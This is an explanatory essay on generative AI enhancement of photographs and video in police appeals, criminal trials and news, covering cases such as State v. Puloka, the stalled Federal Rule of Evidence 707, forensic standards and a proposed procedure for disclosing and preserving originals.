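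The same week, police in Auckland, New Zealand, posted a photograph of a stolen bass guitar they had recovered. The caption described a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the bass in the photograph had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, and commenters mocked the valuation. News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, explains that a staff member had used AI to improve the focus. The manager of the shop that owned the bass confirmed that it was an American-made Fender.

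The tool seems to have replaced a rarer object with a more common one, since budget basses presumably outnumber expensive ones. Nobody outside the police can test that explanation, because the police have not said which tool the staff member used. The error was easy to find because the real bass still existed, its owner knew what it was, and thousands of people can tell a Squier from a Fender. An invented scar or jawline on a suspect could not be checked in this way.

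New Zealand's police policy tells staff to label the output of generative AI and name the tool, unless they have a clear operational reason not to. A label would have warned people about the bass photograph, but the logo would still have been wrong. Vancouver police published a picture of seized cash and drugs with the label "made with AI", and some commenters objected. The police had only wanted to remove the names of the accused, which cropping would have done. CTV News' *Vancouver police explain 'made with AI' image of seized drugs, cash* reports that the police replaced the picture with the original, cropped to leave the names out.

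Looking over a picture before publication is not a reliable safeguard either. In Maine, an officer put an evidence photograph through ChatGPT, which garbled the text on the packaging and removed some items. Police1 reports that department leaders assumed the gibberish was on the actual packaging, and noticed the changes only when the officer showed one of them the original. Even a harmless edit can damage trust. After a sheriff's office in Arkansas used AI to tidy the background of a drug-seizure photograph, people asked whether the arrest and the evidence were real.

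### State v. Puloka

In the leading US decision on AI-enhanced video, the defense wanted to use the enhancement. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges in Washington state over a 2021 shooting. A bystander's blurry phone video, about ten seconds long, was already in evidence. Puloka's lawyers also offered a version that a videographer had sharpened with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro.

The prosecution objected under the Frye test, named after a 1923 case. The test requires anyone who offers evidence from a novel technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The judge decided that this community was forensic video analysts, not the film and video producers who use tools like Topaz. As Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* summarizes the ruling, these analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool,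 could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defense lawyers, notes that the defense expert had no forensic training. The expert did not know what videos the software's model had learned from or whether it used generative AI. In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video under the Frye test. The judge also found that it was not reliable enough to count as expert evidence, and that its slight value did not justify the risk of misleading the jury and holding a "trial within a trial" about the model.

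A prosecution expert had testified that the software multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, so the camera had not recorded most of what the jury would see. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because any enlargement by that factor, including the bicubic interpolation that forensic analysts accept, creates about 15 of every 16 pixels. But bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from its neighbors with a published formula, so another analyst will get the same picture, and the formula contains no information about what hands or guns usually look like. The expert's more serious point was that the software had added information and removed some that the camera did record.

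The trial went ahead with the original video, and the jury convicted Puloka, who received a life sentence without parole. The trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but Resch reports that no appellate court had reversed it and that by December 2025 no published US decision had approved generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. This lack of approvals is weaker evidence against admissibility than a series of rejections would be.

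### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The rule does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the software but cannot explain the result. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four conditions to such output.

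The rule is not in force and may never be. The committee that drafts the evidence rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department voting against. The department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Association for Justice feared that the proposal would make ordinary surveillance footage harder to admit. But the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

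In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not recommend it. The new version, set out by the committee's chair in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), would normally require an expert, allow other proof in exceptional circumstances, and make the party give notice before trial. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs a rule at all, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

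The draft is still useful as a list of questions. An explanatory note advises judges to consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether others can reproduce its output.

Representative training data would not be enough. In the example with 1,000 people, the model's prior matched the population exactly, and posterior sampling still put 300 people in the wrong group. A judge also needs to know how often the system makes errors about individuals in footage similar to the footage in the case.

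Rule 707 would not have changed a case like Puloka's in federal court, because the defense called an expert and Rule 702 would have applied anyway. Rule 707 also covers only output that a party admits came from AI. For suspected fakes, the committee has drafted Rule 901(c) but is holding it in reserve. The objecting party would first have to present evidence that generative AI fabricated the item "in whole or in part". The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

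The committee has seen little need for this rule so far. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The figure is probably a poor measure of enhancement, because a sharpened photograph goes unchallenged if nobody recognizes that it was altered. Without the original file, an objector may also have trouble producing the evidence that the first step requires.

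### Whether courts should ever admit an enhanced image

Some commenters on Rule 707 argued that always requiring an expert is too strict, because unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable. Experts are also expensive, which favors the richer party. Excluding an enhanced image does not stop jurors from guessing, because they will fill in some of a blurred face from their own expectations, which nobody can measure.

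Enhancement can also combine evidence that the camera actually recorded. A video may show a face or a number plate in many frames, each with slightly different information. In the 1,000-person example, one B-like photograph leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favor of group A. A second would make the odds even, and a third would make them 2 to 1 in favor of B, if the errors in the three photographs were independent. Frames from one camera share its angle, lighting and compression, so each adds less than an independent photograph would.

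A completion can even be good evidence that a recording leaves a question open. Suppose the prosecution says that blurred footage shows the defendant. If the defense produces a realistic picture of a visibly different person, and that picture matches the footage when degraded in the same way, the defense has shown that the footage also fits someone else. The picture only has to be possible, but an expert must still establish how the camera degraded the image.

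The case against admission is strongest when a party presents one completed picture as a record of what happened. Sharpness makes such a picture persuasive without making it accurate. Resch cites a 2024 proof that restoration with perfect realism involves at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. Squared error shows a related effect in the earlier example, where skin brightness is either 200 (80% likely) or 80 (20% likely). Always answering with the average, 176, gives a mean squared error of 2,304, while drawing 200 or 80 at random with those probabilities gives 4,608, twice as much.

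Lawyers cannot cross-examine a model, either. They can question the person who ran it, but that person may know as little as the expert in Puloka's case. Saving the model version, settings and seed would let others reproduce the result, but the result could still be wrong, because a program that follows the most-likely rule can return the same wrong face every time.

Judges could reasonably admit enhancements that combine recorded frames by a documented method, and sets of completions that show which details the footage leaves uncertain. They should exclude a single completed face offered as proof of identity, even if the model has been validated on other faces, because a model that is accurate on average still cannot recover features that this camera did not record.

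### What forensic bodies advise

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include US law enforcement agencies, sets standards for forensic video analysis. Resch quotes its warning that machine learning can make it "challenging to identify what processes were applied to the imagery" and to repeat them. The prosecution's expert in Puloka's case testified that SWGDE had cautioned against using tools like Topaz in casework. SWGDE accepts enlargement by nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which analysts can document and repeat.

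A US Justice Department report of December 2024 recommended that developers of AI forensic tools document their training data and that the tools be assessed for demographic bias. Resch adds that guidance from SWGDE and from forensic committees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for validating tools before using them in casework. Resch writes to help lawyers challenge such evidence, but an honest user could meet these demands.

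In *Beyond Blur*, Wang (2026), who works for the company THIRD ENGINE, gives advice on number plates that applies more widely. An examiner should first ask what information remains in the footage and how far it can support an interpretation. The footage may reveal part of a plate, narrow a character to several candidates, or leave a position unresolved. If one character could be 8 or B and another 0 or D, the examiner should report all four possible plates, whereas a generative model would probably return just one of them, in sharp characters.

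A face recognition program ranks photographs by their similarity to the picture it receives. If a generative model invented the nose and jaw in that picture, people with a similar nose and jaw will rank higher. A detective who then compares the top candidate with the completed picture may see a striking match, but part of that match is with features the model invented. Recognition can also become less accurate, as it did when Luevano and colleagues replaced ordinary interpolation with a super-resolution network. Investigators should search with the original or a conventionally enlarged copy, and compare every candidate with the original.

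### A procedure for each use

Before anyone decides whether to use a completion, they should take these steps.

1. Save the original file unchanged. Record its hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters it.
2. List the details on which the decision depends, such as a face, a logo or the position of a hand.
3. Look for recorded evidence of those details in other frames, other cameras or the object itself.
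4. Test which details the input settles, and leave the others as blurred as they were.
5. Decide what the picture is for, and follow the matching row of the table.

| Use | What a completion may do | What to disclose | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigative lead | Suggest possibilities to check, never justify an arrest or a search | Tell supervisors, prosecutors and the defense that AI filled in details, and which ones | The original, every completion, the prompts, model version, settings and seeds, and the leads that failed |
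| Public appeal | Nothing that affects a face, a marking or an object people are meant to recognize | Publish the original, and describe any cropping or brightening | The original, the published version, and the tips received |
| Proof of identity | Show that the footage fits more than one person, never show which person it was | Give the other side the original, the method, the error rates and the rejected versions before trial | Everything needed to repeat the work, including the software |
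| News illustration | Appear only when the altered picture is itself the story | Put a label inside the picture, and show the original next to it | The original, its source, all edits, and any correction |

When investigators use a completed image as a lead, they should generate many completions, because seeing only one face encourages them to look for one person. If they stop at the first completion that resembles someone they already suspect, they have used the model to confirm their suspicion. If they keep the failed leads, the defense can find out whether this happened. Any arrest must rest on independent evidence, such as phone records or a witness who never saw the completion.

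A public appeal needs a stricter rule because it reaches people who cannot check the picture. If an invented face resembles one adult in 100,000 and a million adults see it, about ten of them will look like it. A witness who sees the completed face may also come to remember it instead of the real one. When the original is too blurred for anyone to recognize a face, police can still describe the height, clothing and direction of travel it shows.

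In court, the party that offers an enhancement should have to show how the method performs on footage of similar quality, with results for the relevant groups. The jury should see the original before the enhanced version. The opposing party should get the original file early enough to run its own tests.

Newsrooms can follow NPR's Minneapolis coverage, which showed the frame of the masked agent and the Grok picture together and explained that AI cannot unmask people. The label belongs inside the picture because captions often disappear when people share it. If a picture comes from the police, an editor should ask for the original file and ask whether anyone has used AI on the picture. A completion that an investigator made as a private lead has to go through the procedure again before anyone publishes it or presents it in court.
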